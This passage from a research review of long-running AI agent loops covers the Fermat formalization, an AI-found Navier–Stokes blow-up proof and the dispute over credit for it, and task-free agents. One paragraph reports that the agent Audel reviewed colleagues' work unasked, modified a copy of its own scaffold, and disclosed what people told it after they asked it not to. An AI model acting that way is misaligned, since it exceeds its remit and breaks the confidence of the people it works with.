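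The agents were poor at predicting how long a step would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, which they finished that evening. On the tenth day, a step that an agent had expected to take weeks took just over two hours. If they had followed a rule to abandon steps with long estimates, they would have dropped both.

Deciding when to stop was easier, because the run was over once no statement in the graph remained open. But Prove2Me had checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems below it in the graph were correct. One agent therefore told the team to describe the theorem as proved on the platform, pending a full recheck. People then recompiled all 29,511 theorems together and ran two outside checking tools, which accepted the proof.

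The proof is correct but poorly made in other ways. It has 13 million lines. According to an assessment Claude wrote afterwards, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of text found elsewhere, and one basic lemma appears more than 300 times. Updating to a newer version of Lean meant repairing 19% of the proof files individually. Much of this came from dividing the work so finely, with each agent proving its theorem in isolation.

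Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Imperial project, called it an extraordinary achievement. But according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also said it shows what formalization can now do but nothing about mathematics itself.

### Where the Navier–Stokes method came from

The Navier–Stokes result, unlike the Fermat proof, was new. Mathematicians had not known whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. This question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers \$1 million each. The agents proved that a fluid can do this when a smooth outside force acts on it.

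According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard rumours on September 1 that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They had just begun training a much stronger model, and they set it to work on every open prize problem and a few others.

The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Two ask for a proof that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, and two ask for a proof that it can break down. Staff divided the search by giving the two kinds to separate groups of agents, so they didn't have to guess which outcome was true.

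About 100 agents then solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out friction, in around 50 hours. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. During the run, staff also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model and used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

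The search took 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 to write and check the Lean version. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, an average of 13 million for each of the 10,000 agents, so the run depended at least as much on the number of agents as on how long each one worked. OpenAI used another 170 billion tokens on the other problems, including Euler.

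People therefore decided where to direct the effort, based partly on a rumour and partly on what the agents had found. The proof also built on a published strategy, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. They combined an infinite sequence of smooth solutions, or layers, so that the total reached infinite speed. Each layer needed only a smooth outside force, but the forces added up to a rough one, which the prize rules did not allow. The remaining task was to find a similar construction with a smooth total force.

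According to Scientific American, most experts had thought the force made no difference and left it out when they wrote down the problem. So the idea of using it was an important human contribution. The agents could search a stored copy of the internet, so they could have read the published papers.

The dispute is about unpublished work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had worked on the same strategy for about a year in a private collaboration. In August, with much help from language models, including OpenAI's, they solved the Euler problem with a smooth force. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about them, although they had not solved Navier–Stokes. According to Quanta Magazine, a statement by Buckmaster suggests that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to this work. Buckmaster does not claim to know whether they did.

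OpenAI denies it, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release and that the proofs differ significantly. In its announcement, the company said that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) sets out the timeline. By OpenAI's account, its agents began work two days before Buckmaster first contacted the company. That timing does not settle whether the pair's data helped improve the models, which outsiders cannot check without OpenAI's records.

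If the private work did reach the model, people contributed more of the method than OpenAI's account suggests. Even if it did not, people chose the problem, and the general strategy came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The agents still took a step that nobody had published, and a proof checker confirmed it. No person is known to have produced the finished proof.

### Loops with no task

In all five runs, someone wanted a specific result. A loop can also run without a task, which is a closer test of whether continuing by itself produces anything new.

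Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026), a collaboration with MIT, is a scaffold whose agent keeps generating text between messages. A loop repeatedly prompts the model for its next thought, given its earlier ones. A thought can also start an action, such as running a command. Messages from people enter the same stream of text as everything else, and the model need not respond to them. Each run schedules the next, so in normal use the process never ends.

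Staff at the institute shared one such agent, Audel, for a few weeks. On its first day, Audel sent a colleague an unrequested audit of eight abandoned code branches, then corrected its own count ten minutes later. It also reviewed unfinished work by two people without being asked and found a hardcoded model name. It has been modifying a copy of its own scaffold. It often returned to old topics, and it revealed what people had told it even after they asked it not to.

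Audel therefore found useful things to do without instructions. But it worked among programmers who kept sending messages and changing their code, and both reviews came from material they had produced. The programmers may have supplied most of the novelty. The institute's examples are anecdotes about its own software, with no count of how many projects Audel started, finished or repeated.

In an informal experiment, a developer removed most of that outside input. The developer gave Claude web search, a place to run code and a journal, told it the conversation would never end, and set no task. A smaller model kept a summary of about 5,000 tokens as Claude's memory. Each simulated day lasted 24 minutes, with messages giving the time. The developer tried four personalities: neutral, optimistic, pessimistic, and an emotional one modelled on Dostoyevsky.

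All four versions began with different subjects and turned to consciousness, existence or AI within five turns. The neutral version chose an article about mapping a fly's brain because it mentioned simulating consciousness. The pessimistic version focused on an argument that AI cannot be conscious. The emotional version read Anne Frank and wrote a poem shortly before the program reached its turn limit, which ended the conversation.

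The developer saw no circular behaviour and thought the convergence might reflect something about the model itself. There are simpler explanations. The program told Claude that it was in an endless conversation and had it record its feelings, which would lead many writers towards the same themes. All four versions also used the same model. Four short conversations cannot show whether the topics would have changed after a week or with a different prompt.

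These two cases suggest that an agent without a task will find something to do, and that its choices depend heavily on input from outside the loop. They are much too weak to show whether such an agent eventually runs out of new ideas.

### Long tasks and a supply of new results

Finishing a long task is different from continuing to produce new results. At their peak, the agents in the Fermat run proved thousands of theorems a day, but each one served a proof that mathematicians already had, and the agents had nothing left to prove once they finished. The compiler and the games also had fixed specifications. These runs are good evidence that loops can complete far more work than fits in one call, given a capable model, saved state and good checks.

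Continuing to produce new results also requires repeatedly finding worthwhile problems. In the Navier–Stokes run, the agents produced two important new results within days, counting the one on the Euler problem, but staff chose both problems from questions that mathematicians had already judged important. Nobody has measured any of these runs against Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, which requires continuing novelty.

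Agents in long runs of AI research can improve their scores without finding many new approaches. *EdgeBench* measured whether scores kept rising, which can happen through small refinements of a single idea. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) also categorized the approaches agents took in such research, and only three counted as new after people reviewed the candidates by hand.

### Which help to remove

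The most informative test would prevent people from redirecting the run partway through. Other kinds of help are easier to assess, because anyone can read a specification or a test suite and judge how much of the answer it contains. People redirect a run when the agents are stuck or working on the wrong thing, which is when the loop alone has failed. Redirection can also leave little trace in the finished product. Without Carlini's account, someone examining the compiler would not know that the agents building it had once all been fixing the same bug.

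Researchers could give agents a large project with a similar bottleneck and every tool needed to get past it, then run it in three ways: with a person who can intervene at any time, with only a fixed script that asks the agents at regular intervals whether they are stuck, and with no intervention. The scripted run matters because a fixed prompt may be enough to get the agents past the bottleneck. In one task from *Beyond Final Scores*, a script asked the agent after every five saved changes whether progress had stalled. After one such prompt, the agent switched from refining Python code to writing in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

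If the agents succeeded without help, the objection would be much weaker for long projects. If they needed only the script, a simple rule in the scaffold could do what people now do. If they needed the person, whoever was watching would deserve much of the credit for runs like the C compiler. The project would have to be new, because Carlini has published his solution and later models may have learned it in training.

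The same design could test whether agents keep producing new results if they also had to choose their own problems. Experts could then judge the results over several months without knowing whether a person or an agent had chosen each problem.
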